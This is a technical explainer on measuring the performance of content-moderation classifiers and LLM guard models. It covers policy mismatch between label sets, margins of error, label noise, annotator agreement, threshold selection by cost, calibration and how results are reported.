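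Every set of labels reflects a policy about what counts as harmful, and a classifier built for another policy loses points even when it follows its own policy perfectly. Markov and colleagues compared OpenAI's model with Perspective, which Jigsaw runs, and each generally scored higher on its own company's labels. OpenAI's model had the higher AUPRC in every category of OpenAI's dataset that both could score. On comments from Jigsaw, Perspective was ahead on four of five labels, including threats (0.749 against 0.614), even though OpenAI had used some of Jigsaw's training data.

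Mapping one list of categories to another loses detail. To test the original Llama Guard on the OpenAI dataset, Ghosh and colleagues had to map hate, hateful threats, harassment, violence and graphic violence to its single category for violence and hate. They also mapped sexual content involving minors to the category for sexual content. When Inan and colleagues scored Llama Guard one category at a time, its AUPRC was lower than on the merged label. One reason is that it lost points for choosing the wrong category even when it correctly classified a text as unsafe.

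Google's guard model ShieldGemma does not directly predict self-harm, so its developers put OpenAI's definitions into the prompt, obtained a prediction for each category and merged the predictions (*ShieldGemma*, 2024). They treated each text as a reply to an empty prompt, whereas Inan and colleagues treated it as a user's prompt, although web pages resemble neither prompts nor chatbot replies. Guard models can apply different rules to prompts and replies, so results from the two studies aren't strictly comparable.

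Mismatched policies can also make a model's probabilities unreliable. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, measured the expected calibration error of six guard models on seven sets of prompts. WildGuard had the lowest average error, 14.4%, but its error on the OpenAI dataset was 33.8%, the highest of the six. On the same dataset, the "defensive" version of NVIDIA's Aegis guard, which counts texts that call for caution as unsafe, had an error of 30.2%, compared with 15.7% for the "permissive" version, which counts them as safe. This difference in policy may account for much of the gap because the dataset has so many borderline texts, although the defensive version also had the larger error on ToxicChat (20.5% against 8.2%).

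The endpoint's categories no longer exactly match the dataset's labels. Its current model has categories for illicit advice, so it may give a high score to instructions for shoplifting, which none of the eight public labels covers. An evaluation that uses the highest of all 13 scores would count that as a false positive. Using only the scores for the eight original categories would avoid this problem, but the definitions of those categories have also changed.

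Guard models that read the policy as part of their input can reduce the mismatch. Llama Guard's AUPRC on this dataset rose above the endpoint's when Llama Guard's prompt included OpenAI's categories and a few examples. In *Shieldstral*, Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer yes-or-no questions about whatever policy it receives. They report that it can match or outperform much larger models with fixed categories.

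### Recent uses of the dataset

Some newer evaluations reuse the texts, but their scores can't be compared with the ones above. *BELLS-O* (2026), a benchmark for moderation tools, takes some of its examples from the OpenAI dataset and five others. Its researchers sorted the texts into their own categories and excluded borderline texts. Of the benchmark's 1,400 examples, 1,100 are harmful, so the chance level of AUPRC is 0.79. The endpoint's score of 0.87 is well above chance on the original dataset but would be mediocre on this one.

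*aiXamine* (2025), a platform for testing language models, includes a test called "OpenAI Moderation" that scores language models rather than classifiers. It sends the dataset's texts to a language model as prompts, and the score is the share of replies that the moderation endpoint doesn't flag. Every unsafe reply that the endpoint misses therefore raises the language model's safety score.

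## How far can small samples and wrong labels move the results?

Published tables of toxicity scores usually omit the margin of error, although some scores depend on very few messages. On ToxicChat's test half, chance alone can move recall by several percentage points. Wrong labels can matter even more. If 1% of the messages labeled benign were actually toxic, a perfect classifier would have a measured precision of only 88.5%.

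### Margins of error for recall and precision

Recall is a share of the harmful messages, so its margin of error depends on how many of those the test set contains, not on the size of the whole set. A common approximation for the 95% confidence interval is

recall ± 1.96 × √(recall × (1 − recall) / n),

where n is the number of harmful messages. The OpenAI moderation endpoint's flag had a recall of 14.5% on ToxicChat. With 362 harmful prompts, the margin is 3.6 percentage points, so the interval runs from roughly 11% to 18%. If researchers repeated the test on many new samples of the same kind, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true recall. Halving the margin would take four times as many harmful prompts, which at ToxicChat's prevalence means labeling about 20,000 prompts.

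The margin of error for precision depends on the number of flags. About 53 of the endpoint's 65 flags were correct. Wilson's formula, which works better for small samples, gives an interval of 70% to 89% for precision. The false positive rate is based on only about 12 wrongly flagged prompts, and its interval is 0.15% to 0.44%. At a prevalence of 1%, the flag's precision could therefore be from 25% to 50%.

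These intervals account only for chance in which examples are in the test set. Results also vary between training runs. When Lin and colleagues trained RoBERTa five times on the ConvAbuse dataset, its recall on ToxicChat had a standard deviation of 10.6 percentage points, about four times what the sampling of test prompts would produce.

### How many messages are behind a low false positive rate?

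A 0.1% false positive rate on 4,721 benign prompts works out at 4.7 prompts, so a threshold that respects the limit can wrongly flag at most four. A limit of 0.01% allows none. Recall at 0.01% is therefore the share of harmful prompts that a detector catches before its first false alarm. Hu and colleagues reported recall at both limits, which converts to these counts out of 362:

| Detector | Caught at 0.1% | Recall at 0.1% | 95% interval | Caught at 0.01% |
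|---|---|---|---|---|
| MULI | 154 | 42.54% | 38–48% | 87 |
| OpenAI endpoint | 22 | 6.08% | 4–9% | 10 |
| Llama Guard | 19 | 5.25% | 3–8% | 5 |

MULI's lead is far too large to be chance, but the endpoint and Llama Guard differ by only three prompts.

Even these intervals are too narrow, because they treat the threshold as fixed. The threshold depends on a few high-scoring benign prompts, which would be different in another sample. A threshold that gives four false positives on this test set could have an actual false positive rate anywhere from about 0.02% to 0.2%.

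At a false positive rate of 0.01%, each detector's threshold depends on a single benign prompt. On LMSYS-Chat-1M, MULI had higher recall than the endpoint at a rate of 0.1% but lower recall at 0.01% (53.6% against 57.0%). One unusual benign prompt could have caused that reversal.

If a classifier raises no false alarms on n benign messages, its actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n. For 4,721 prompts, that is 0.06%. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 benign messages with no false alarms.

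### Confidence intervals for AUPRC

Boyd, Eng and Page (2013), in *Area under the Precision-Recall Curve*, recommend two simple intervals. The first treats AUPRC as if it were a share of the harmful messages:

AUPRC ± 1.96 × √(AUPRC × (1 − AUPRC) / n).

Here n is again the number of harmful messages, because that number limits how many levels of recall the curve can have. The endpoint's AUPRC of 0.631 in Hu and colleagues' test has an interval of 0.58 to 0.68.

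This interval can extend past 1. With 25 harmful messages and an AUPRC of 0.90, it runs from 0.78 to 1.02. The second interval stays between 0 and 1 because it is calculated on the log-odds of AUPRC, ln(AUPRC / (1 − AUPRC)), where the standard error is 1 / √(n × AUPRC × (1 − AUPRC)). Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back gives 0.71 to 0.97.

Many researchers use the bootstrap instead. They draw a new test set at random from the original one, with replacement, so that some messages appear several times and others not at all, and recalculate AUPRC. They repeat both steps perhaps 1,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results. Boyd, Eng and Page advise drawing the harmful and benign messages separately, so that every new set has the original prevalence.

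They compared these methods on simulated data with a known true AUPRC, using 10,000 datasets for each setting. Both formulas gave intervals that contained the true value at least 95% of the time. Bootstrap intervals generally contained it less often, approaching 95% only as the datasets grew. Intervals from ten-fold cross-validation contained it even less often, less than 75% of the time in some settings.

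The bootstrap works poorly when a dataset has few harmful messages. A dataset of 200 messages with a prevalence of 10% has 20 harmful ones, and resamples of those 20 represent the wider population poorly. Each resample also leaves out some messages, so it behaves like a smaller dataset, where AUPRC estimates are more biased.

The first formula's interval can be wider than necessary when there are many positives. Beam resampled 69,973 hospital records, of which 6,277 were readmissions, and got an interval from 0.160 to 0.173 for an AUPRC of 0.166. The formula gives 0.157 to 0.175.

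### Comparing two classifiers on the same messages

The difference between two classifiers can be statistically significant even if their confidence intervals overlap. In Hu and colleagues' test, Llama Guard's AUPRC was 0.701, with an interval from 0.65 to 0.75 that overlaps with the endpoint's. But if the two results were independent, the 95% interval for the difference of 0.070 would be about 0.001 to 0.139, which just excludes zero.

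Both classifiers scored the same prompts, so their results aren't independent. A sample with unusually hard prompts tends to lower both AUPRCs, and this partly cancels out in the difference. A paired comparison therefore usually gives a narrower interval than one that treats the results as independent. In a paired bootstrap, researchers calculate the difference between the two AUPRCs on each resampled test set. The statistics program MedCalc reports a bootstrap interval for this difference, and according to its manual, two areas are significantly different if the interval excludes zero. A paired bootstrap requires each classifier's score for every prompt, which published tables don't provide.

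McNemar's test compares the recall of two classifiers using only the harmful messages that one catches and the other misses. If the classifiers are equally good, each of these messages is equally likely to have been caught by either one. The endpoint caught 22 harmful prompts at a 0.1% false positive rate and Llama Guard caught 19, but the published figures don't show how many prompts both caught. In the case most favorable to the endpoint, it caught all 19 of Llama Guard's prompts plus three more. If the classifiers were equally good, all three would favor the same one a quarter of the time, just as three coin tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time. The p-value is therefore 0.25, well above the usual cutoff of 0.05. Any other overlap gives a higher p-value, so the difference can't be statistically significant.

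### What wrong labels do to the scores

All these intervals assume the labels are correct. Suppose 1% of ToxicChat's 4,721 benign test labels are wrong, so 47 harmful prompts count as benign. A perfect classifier would flag those 47 along with the 362 prompts labeled harmful, and its measured precision would be 362/409, or 88.5%.

Recall at a strict false positive limit falls much more. If those 47 prompts are spread evenly through the perfect classifier's top 409, the classifier reaches its fifth apparent false alarm after catching about 38 of the 362 prompts labeled harmful, so its measured recall at a 0.1% false positive rate would be about 10%.

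The same rate of error in the benign labels lowers measured precision more when harm is rarer. If 1% of benign labels were wrong, a perfect classifier's measured precision would be about 50% at a prevalence of 1% and under 4% at 0.04%. Errors in the harmful labels matter less here. If 1% of those 362 labels were wrong, a perfect classifier would appear to miss about four prompts, and its measured recall would be 98.9%.

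Nobody has published ToxicChat's true label error rate, but part of it can be estimated from a trial of the automatic filter that labeled the easiest prompts benign. The filter missed one of 48 toxic prompts. At that rate, about five of the 2,230 filtered prompts in the test half would be harmful. One miss in 48 is also compatible with a true miss rate of up to 11%, which would mean about 30 harmful prompts. Even five could account for all the false positives allowed at a 0.1% false positive rate, if a good detector gave them high scores.

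### Agreement corrected for chance

Labels can also be debatable without being clearly wrong, and annotator disagreement helps measure this. In a trial with 720 prompts, of which 7.22% were toxic, Lin and colleagues found 96.11% agreement. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025), which introduces Roblox Guard, calls this "high agreement", but two people who each labeled 7.22% of prompts toxic at random would already agree on 86.6% of them (0.0722² + 0.9278²).

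Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

For the trial, kappa is (0.961 − 0.866) / (1 − 0.866), or about 0.7, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This assumes that 96.11% is the agreement between two annotators who each called 7.22% of prompts toxic. Lin and colleagues had four annotators and don't explain how they calculated the figure. If all four agreed on 96.11% of prompts, kappa would be between about 0.81 and 0.86.

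If there were only two annotators, the trial figures would mean that they disagreed on 28 prompts and that each called 52 toxic, including 38 that both called toxic. Either annotator would have a precision and recall of 73% when judged against the other's labels. The final labels should be more consistent because the annotators discussed every conflict.

Other moderation studies report lower kappas. In *Toxicity in Twitch Chats* (2026), human raters had an average kappa of 0.55 with each other and 0.53 with a language model. In *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), Anthropic's language model Haiku labeled news comments, about 7.6% of which were toxic. It caught 65.1% of the toxic comments and wrongly flagged 18.8% of the others, so it agreed with the original labels on 80% of comments, but kappa was only 0.25. Labeling every comment benign would have given 92% agreement and a kappa of zero.

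Kappa depends on prevalence, so its values aren't directly comparable between datasets. With the same recall and false positive rate, Haiku's kappa would be 0.46 if half the comments were toxic.

Markov and colleagues also found raw agreement misleading when they audited OpenAI's labels, because true negatives were so common. For each category, they instead rechecked ten texts that annotators had labeled undesired and ten that the model scored above 0.5, then calculated F1 with the auditors' labels as the truth. Choosing texts this way finds more errors per text reviewed, but it can't find harmful texts that both the annotator and the model missed.

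### Recent audits of moderation benchmarks

Recent audits have found many labels that reviewers considered wrong, but two of the most striking results come from audits that checked only a classifier's apparent mistakes. For *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), the developers of a guard model reviewed 1,420 of its failures on English safety benchmarks and judged the benchmark label wrong in 51.5% of them. They rejected the labels of 77% of the supposedly harmful prompts that the guard had missed, such as a request for 20 paraphrases of "I hate you", but only 3% of the labels behind its apparent false alarms. Correcting the labels lowered the smaller model's measured miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1%.

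In *CourtGuard*, Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026) tested a system in which language models debate whether a reply breaks a written policy. They reviewed cases where the system disagreed with a benchmark's labels, and changed a label only if all three human auditors agreed with the system. In a sample of 270 ToxicChat conversations, they changed 39 labels (14.44%). With the new labels, F1 rose from 0.58 to 0.78 for one version of their system and from 0.53 to 0.66 for WildGuard, but fell from 0.50 to 0.48 for xGuard, another guard.

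Reviewing only the messages where the classifier and the label disagree favors the classifier. Every corrected label turns one of its errors into a success, while messages where both are wrong still count as successes. Wrong labels are also much more common among these disagreements than among all messages. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) describes the same problem in image recognition, where benchmarks built from images that models get wrong contain an unusually large share of wrong labels.

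Some of the changed labels may not have been mistakes. ToxicChat's labels apply to prompts, but CourtGuard judges replies under policies from OpenAI and the industry group MLCommons. HaloGuard's developers used their own policy. Both audits therefore partly measure differences between policies.

In *Safety-Flag* (2026), two language models relabeled a balanced sample of 25 items from each of several moderation benchmarks, rather than a selection of failures. Both models agreed with every original label in the XSTest sample. But even if all 25 labels are correct, that result is still compatible with an error rate of about 11% across XSTest.

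### Estimating recall in live traffic

Recall is hard to measure in live traffic because random samples contain so few harmful messages. At a prevalence of 0.04%, a random sample of 10,000 messages would contain about four harmful ones. Estimating recall to within ten percentage points takes about 100 harmful messages, which would require reviewing roughly 250,000 random messages.

A more efficient method is to divide the traffic into bands by classifier score and review a larger share of the high-scoring messages. The estimated number of harmful messages in each band is the band's size times the share of its reviewed messages that were harmful. In this invented example, the classifier scores a million messages and flags only the top band.

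| Score band | Messages | Reviewed | Harmful found | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (flagged) | 500 | 250 | 100 | 200 |
| Middle | 9,500 | 950 | 10 | 100 |
| Low | 990,000 | 3,000 | 0 | 0 |

The estimated recall is 200/300, or 67%. Using the raw counts of harmful messages found would give 100/110, or 91%, which is too high because reviewers checked half of the flagged messages but a much smaller share of the others. A random sample of 4,200 messages would probably have contained only one or two harmful ones.

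The low band remains the main source of uncertainty. If reviewers find no harmful messages in a sample of 3,000, the rate could still be 0.1%, or 990 harmful messages in the whole band, which would lower recall to 16%. Showing that the band contains fewer than 100 harmful messages would take about 30,000 reviews that find none. User reports or a second classifier can be used to split the band further, so that reviewers spend more time where harm is more likely, but every message must still have a known, nonzero chance of review.

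*A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) used a similar method to estimate labeling errors. A language model labeled the conversations, and a second program flagged the labels most likely to be wrong. Reviewers checked the flagged conversations and 5,000 unflagged ones, and found 11 errors among the 5,000. From this sample, the researchers estimated that 129 errors remained in the corpus, or 0.105% of unflagged conversations. The error rate in the sample itself was higher, at 0.22%, presumably because the researchers sampled some groups more heavily and corrected for it in their estimate.

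Reviewers' mistakes also affect the results more in the low band. In the invented example, each harmful message found there would count as 330. If reviewers wrongly labeled one benign message in 1,000 as harmful, they would mislabel about three in the low band, which would inflate the estimated number of harmful messages by about 990. A second reviewer should therefore check every harmful label in that band.

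## How should a threshold be chosen and the results reported?

The best threshold depends on how much worse it is to miss a harmful message than to flag a benign one, and on how rare harmful messages are where the classifier runs. Benchmark results can't determine either of these, but they can show how well a classifier ranks messages and how it performs at a threshold the researchers fixed before seeing the test labels.

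### Weighing false alarms against misses

Let c be the cost of a false alarm and m the cost of a miss, in any common unit. If a message has probability q of being harmful, flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − q) × c, because the flag does damage only if the message is benign. Passing it has an expected cost of q × m. Flagging is cheaper when (1 − q) × c is less than q × m, which rearranges to

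q > c / (c + m).

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the operator should flag everything with a probability above 0.1. If a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, the threshold rises to 0.8. A threshold of 0.5 is right only when the two errors are equally bad. Conversely, a threshold of 0.02 implies that a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm.

The rule requires calibrated scores because q has to be a real probability. An operator with enough labeled messages can skip calibration by weighting each error by its severity, adding up the weighted errors at each threshold, and choosing the threshold with the lowest total.

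### A day of one million messages

A service that handles a million messages a day, of which 0.1% are harmful, receives 1,000 harmful messages and 999,000 benign ones. A classifier with 39% recall at a 1% false positive rate catches 390 of the harmful messages, misses 610 and wrongly flags 9,990 benign ones. Hu and colleagues measured that recall for the OpenAI moderation endpoint on ToxicChat. The remaining rows of this table use their recall figures at two other false positive rates.

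| False positive rate | Harmful messages caught | Benign messages flagged | Precision | Extra false alarms per extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 61 | 999 | 5.8% | 16 |
| 1% | 390 | 9,990 | 3.8% | 27 |
| 10% | 862 | 99,900 | 0.9% | 190 |

The last column compares each row with the one above it, and the top row with flagging nothing. Moving from a 0.1% to a 1% false positive rate catches another 329 harmful messages and adds 8,991 false alarms, or 27 for each extra message caught. That is worthwhile if a miss is more than 27 times as bad as a false alarm. Moving from 1% to 10% is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 190 times as bad.

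An operator who considers a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm should use none of these three thresholds. At a 1% false positive rate, the day's errors would be as bad as 16,090 false alarms (610 misses counted ten times each, plus 9,990 false alarms), while flagging nothing would be as bad as 10,000.

Sensible thresholds can therefore be very low when harm is this rare. If the endpoint's scores were calibrated for this traffic, the threshold that gives a 1% false positive rate would be between 0.005 and 0.035, and a threshold of 0.5 would flag very little.

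### Automatic blocking and human review

An automatic filter running at the 1% rate would wrongly block about 26 messages for every harmful one it stopped. If moderators read the flagged messages before anyone acts on them, a false alarm only takes up reading time. This makes c smaller, so the threshold can be lower, as long as there are enough moderators. At 30 seconds per message, reading 10,380 flagged messages takes about 87 hours, which is an eight-hour shift for each of eleven people. Review is too slow for a chatbot prompt whose sender is waiting for a reply, but it suits less urgent decisions, such as whether to ban an account.

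A service can also use two thresholds, blocking the messages it is most sure about and sending the doubtful ones to moderators. Let b be the cost of wrongly blocking a message and r the cost of reviewing one, and assume that moderators always decide correctly. Passing a message costs q × m on average, blocking it costs (1 − q) × b, and reviewing it costs r. Review is the cheapest of the three when

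r/m < q < 1 − r/b.

With r = 1, b = 20 and m = 100, the service should pass messages whose probability of being harmful is below 1%, block those above 95% and review the rest. Increasing r raises the lower threshold and lowers the upper one, which narrows the range sent to review.

*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* tested something similar with its guard model, ResponseGuard. When the guard set aside the half of cases it was least confident about, its error rate on the other half was 5.5%, compared with 17.2% on all cases. A service handling a million messages a day could not have people review half of them, so it would have to refer a much smaller share or send the doubtful cases to a slower model first.

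### Maximizing F1

Many researchers choose the threshold with the highest F1. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that for calibrated scores, this threshold is half of the highest F1. For example, if a calibrated classifier's highest F1 is 0.80, the threshold is 0.40.

This follows from the formula for F1, which is twice the number of true positives divided by the sum of the number of flagged messages and the number of harmful ones. Flagging one more message adds 1 to the denominator and, on average, 2q to the numerator. F1 rises if 2q is greater than the current F1, so lowering the threshold raises F1 until q reaches half of F1. *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) derives the same result with calculus. It also shows that a related measure, proportional to precision times recall, has its best threshold at half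 the precision, so a small change in the formula moves the best threshold.

F1 can't exceed 1, so the threshold that maximizes it is never above 0.5. Maximizing F1 is therefore the wrong rule for anyone who considers false alarms worse than misses. The rule also makes how much worse a miss is than a false alarm depend on how good the classifier is. A miss is treated as 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm when the best F1 is 0.80, and 19 times as bad when it is 0.10. A classifier that gives every message the same score gets its highest F1 by flagging everything.

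Lipton and colleagues saw the effect in practice when they built a system to tag medical articles with 26,853 subject terms. They chose thresholds to maximize the average F1 over all terms. For some rare terms that the system could barely recognize, the chosen threshold was close to zero, and the system gave tags such as "Platypus" to more than a third of the test articles. A moderation team that tunes each category for F1 could likewise end up flagging a large share of messages for a rare category such as hateful threats.

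Under the F1 rule, the decision about one message also depends on the others in its batch. In an example from Lipton and colleagues, the rule flags a message with a probability of 0.1 if that is the highest in its batch. It does not flag the same message if every other message in a large batch has a probability of 0.5, because the best threshold is then about 1/3. Under the cost rule, the decision is the same in both batches.

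The choice of threshold also depends on prevalence. Of the endpoint's three operating points, the one with a 10% false positive rate has the highest F1 on ToxicChat, at 0.54. In the million-message example, the one with a 1% false positive rate has the highest F1, at only 0.07.

### Fixing a false positive rate or a minimum precision

To fix the false positive rate at 1%, an operator scores a large set of benign messages and sets the threshold so that 1% of them reach it. This requires no harmful examples and no estimate of how bad a missed harmful message is compared with a false alarm. It suits a service that has decided how many ordinary users it is willing to disturb.

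The rule's weakness is that it doesn't account for how many harmful messages are caught in exchange for the false alarms. At a 1% false positive rate, Hu and colleagues' own detector, MULI, would catch 812 harmful messages in the million-message example, compared with 390 for the endpoint. Both would wrongly flag 9,990 harmless messages. If a miss were 20 times as bad as a false alarm, using MULI at that rate would be better than flagging nothing, but using the endpoint would be worse.

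A minimum precision is easier to explain to users, because it limits the share of flags that are wrong. It can be very hard to meet when harm is rare. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a classifier with 39% recall reaches 50% precision only if it flags at most one in about 2,560 benign messages. To maintain that precision, the threshold also has to rise whenever prevalence falls, which an operator may not notice until users complain.

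Precision is an average over all flags, so it can hide flags that are not worth making. Suppose a classifier gives 100 messages a 0.9 probability of being harmful and another 100 a probability of 0.1. Flagging all 200 has an expected precision of 50%, but 90 of the second hundred would be expected to be false alarms. An operator who considers a false alarm as bad as a missed harmful message should flag only the first hundred.

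### Correcting the scores

Operators who want to apply the cost rule often have to calibrate the scores first. Three common corrections are simplest to write in terms of log-odds. A message with score s has log-odds z = ln(s / (1 − s)), which is zero when s is 0.5.

| Method | Corrected log-odds | Can it change decisions at 0.5? |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | z / T | No |
| Platt scaling | a × z + b | Yes, unless b is zero |
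| Prior-shift correction | z + ln(new prior odds / old prior odds) | Yes |

**Temperature scaling** divides all log-odds by one positive number, T, which the operator chooses to best fit the scores to a set of labeled messages. A T above 1 reduces overconfidence. With T = 2, a score of 0.98 becomes 0.875. Dividing by T doesn't change the sign of the log-odds, so every message stays on the same side of 0.5, but decisions at other thresholds can change. With T = 2, a score of 0.20 becomes 0.33, so a filter with a threshold of 0.25 would start flagging that message.

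Platt scaling fits a multiplier a and a constant b, and b can move messages across the 0.5 threshold. With a = 0.5 and b = −2, a score of 0.98 becomes 0.49, so a message that was flagged before scaling now passes.

The **prior-shift correction** adjusts scores for a difference in prevalence between the calibration data and live traffic. If nothing else differs, Bayes' theorem implies that replacing the old prior odds with the new ones is enough. For example, if a classifier's scores are calibrated for ToxicChat's prevalence of 7.1% but live traffic has a prevalence of 0.1%, the prior odds fall by a factor of 76, so a score of 0.50 becomes 0.013 and a score of 0.90 becomes 0.11. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.02 on the corrected score, or 0.60 on the original score.

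None of the three changes the ranking, because each applies the same increasing function to every score (as long as a is positive in Platt scaling). AUPRC, AUROC and the available operating points therefore stay the same. If a classifier has several categories, however, correcting each category differently before taking the highest score can reorder the messages, for better or worse.

Some guards have an assumed prevalence built into their default threshold. Lek and colleagues flag a text when LLaDA-Guard's score, a difference between two log-likelihoods, is above zero, and they state that this assumes equal numbers of safe and unsafe texts. If the score were an exact log-likelihood ratio, the threshold with the lowest expected loss would be ln((1 − p) / p) + ln(c / m), where p is the prevalence, c is the loss from a false alarm and m is the loss from a miss. At a prevalence of 0.1%, with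 a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm, this threshold is 4.6 instead of zero.

### How well calibrated are guard models?

In the most detailed study, from 2024, Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models on 12 datasets and found that most were overconfident. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with 90% to 100% confidence, whether or not the verdict was right. Even the lowest average calibration error on responses, from MD-Judge, was 11.4%.

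A guard model can classify messages well and still be poorly calibrated. On prompts that contained jailbreaks, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but a calibration error of 34.9%. When it judged responses, its calibration error ranged from 9.2% to 37.3% depending on which language model had written them. An operator who calibrates a guard on one chatbot's replies may therefore have to recalibrate it after switching to another.

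Liu and colleagues also tried to repair the scores without retraining the guards. Temperature scaling, fitted on XSTest and applied to all the other datasets, helped only a little with prompts. The average error fell by 2.2 percentage points for the original Llama Guard and by less than one point for the others, or not at all. They then tried two methods that require no labels:

- Contextual calibration asks the guard to judge a blank input and removes whatever preference it shows. This lowered the average error on prompts for five of six guards but raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%.
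- Batch calibration removes the guard's average preference over a whole batch of messages. This raised the average error on prompts for all six.

Both methods add a constant to the log-odds, which in effect moves the threshold. WildGuard gave a blank input a 99.5% chance of being safe, and correcting for that means flagging anything with an original probability of harm above 0.5%. The calibration error rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on the OpenAI moderation dataset, where WildGuard already flagged too much, but fell from 4.4% to 0.2% on SimpleSafetyTests, where every prompt is harmful. Batch calibration has a similar problem when harm is rare, because it treats a guard's tendency to call most messages safe as a bias, even though most of them are safe.

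Some newer guards are better calibrated. Lek and colleagues report an average calibration error of 8.75% for LLaDA-Guard, compared with 13.84% for Qwen3Guard on the same datasets. On a different set of benchmarks, ResponseGuard's error was 4.3%, and rescaling its scores with a single temperature reduced it to 1.5%.

A low average error is still not enough for the cost rule when misses are much worse than false alarms. If the threshold is 1%, the rule depends on whether about 1% of the messages that score near 0.01 are harmful. With an average error of 1.5 percentage points, scores in that range could be off by more than the threshold itself. Checking them directly takes thousands of labeled messages with scores in that range, since even 3,000 should include only about 30 harmful ones.

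### Choosing the threshold on the test set

Researchers sometimes try many thresholds on the test set and report the best result. This overstates performance because the best threshold scores highest partly by chance. Suppose ten thresholds all have a true F1 of 0.50, and chance moves each measured value by about 0.03. If those errors were independent, the highest measured F1 would average almost 0.55. The real effect is smaller because neighboring thresholds flag mostly the same messages.

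Lipton and colleagues call this a winner's curse and show that F1 is especially prone to it when positives are rare. They simulated a useless classifier and, in each run, chose the threshold with the highest F1 on a million labeled examples. Flagging everything has the highest expected F1 for such a classifier. But when the label was rare, the chosen threshold often flagged only a small fraction of the examples, because a few positives ranked at the top by chance were enough to raise the measured F1 above that of flagging everything.

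The F1 scores in *ShieldGemma* are of this kind. It gives an "optimal F1" beside each AUPRC and doesn't describe a separate dataset for choosing the threshold. For the 27-billion-parameter model on ToxicChat, the optimal F1 is 0.729, while Lek and colleagues measured 0.302 at a threshold of 0.5. The AUPRCs also differ (0.811 and 0.637), so part of the gap must come from differences in setup. But with Lek and colleagues' AUPRC of 0.637, some threshold must give an F1 of at least 0.50, so at least 0.20 of the gap comes from the threshold. For the 9-billion-parameter model, the two F1 scores are nearly the same, 0.694 and 0.683.

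The same table compares ShieldGemma's F1 at its best threshold with the OpenAI endpoint's F1 at a worse one, which exaggerates ShieldGemma's lead. On ToxicChat, the endpoint has an F1 of 0.254 and an AUPRC of 0.588. A classifier whose best F1 was 0.254 could have an AUPRC of at most 0.32, so the endpoint must have a higher F1 at some other threshold. An AUPRC of 0.588 requires a best F1 of at least 0.46. At least 0.2 of the 27-billion-parameter ShieldGemma's 0.475 lead in F1 therefore comes from the difference in how the thresholds were chosen.

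Such figures also reappear in other reports. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, lists the same four F1 scores for the two larger ShieldGemma models on ToxicChat and the OpenAI moderation dataset. It labels them simply as F1, next to scores from guards that had no threshold to adjust.

The remedy is to choose the threshold on one set of labeled messages and measure the results on another. ToxicChat's training half can be used to choose the threshold if the classifier was not trained on it. Measuring recall at a fixed false positive rate also involves setting the threshold on the test set's benign messages, but this is less of a problem because the threshold is not chosen to give the best result. The false positive rate at that threshold will still be somewhat different on new messages.

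### Qwen3Guard's strict and loose settings

Qwen3Guard offers two settings instead of a freely chosen threshold. It labels each message safe, controversial or unsafe. The strict setting treats controversial messages as unsafe, and the loose setting treats them as safe. To find controversial examples for training, the Qwen team trained models on different proportions of safe and unsafe data and looked for messages that the models classified differently. This works because the training mix moves the decision boundary. In an early experiment, doubling the share of safe examples made a model stop flagging some borderline messages.

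The better setting does depend on the dataset. The table shows the 8-billion-parameter model's F1 on prompts.

| Dataset | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 0.689 | 0.828 |
| OpenAI moderation dataset | 0.688 | 0.813 |
| WildGuard's test set | 0.889 | 0.856 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.861 | 0.825 |
| Aegis | 0.914 | 0.760 |
| RTP-LX, English prompts | 0.921 | 0.748 |

The Qwen team attributes the pattern to the labels, which are more permissive in ToxicChat and the OpenAI dataset than in Aegis. Multilingual results also conflict. On RTP-LX, the strict setting scored higher in every language the team lists. On a multilingual test in *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), the loose setting averaged 0.871 and the strict one 0.789.

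The report's headline average for this model, 0.900 over seven English prompt datasets, uses whichever setting did better on each dataset. With a single setting throughout, the average is 0.862 (strict) or 0.863 (loose), both below the 0.870 of PolyGuard-Qwen, an older guard in the same table. An operator benefits from having two settings only if they know in advance which one matches the service's rules. The safest way to find out is to label a few hundred of the service's own messages.

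The choice also affects comparisons by other researchers. Lek and colleagues ran Qwen3Guard in strict mode, where its F1 on ToxicChat was well below LLaDA-Guard's 0.776. Its F1 in loose mode, 0.828, would have put it ahead on that dataset.

### When the model changes

A threshold chosen for one version of a model may not suit the next, which is why OpenAI warns developers that policies built on its endpoint's scores may need recalibrating. AUPRC can't show when recalibration is needed, because an update can shift every score without changing their order. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) studied simple classifiers that take a language model's internal activations as input. They found that updating the language model could raise the false positive rate at a fixed threshold from 1% to as much as 15% while AUROC barely changed.

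Operators can check for this without new labels by keeping a set of benign messages and scoring them again after each update. If the classifier flagged 100 of 10,000 before an update and flags 300 afterward at the same threshold, the false positive rate has tripled, far more than chance would explain. Resetting the threshold on the same messages restores the old rate but may not restore the old recall. To check recall, operators also need a set of harmful messages. They need to replace both sets from time to time because what people write about changes.

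### What to report, and why

Researchers report AUPRC because they don't know which threshold their readers will use. A children's game and a tool for novelists might run the same classifier at very different thresholds, and AUPRC summarizes how well it ranks messages across thresholds. *ShieldGemma* similarly argues for guards that return probabilities, because developers can't set a threshold to suit their product if a guard answers only yes or no.

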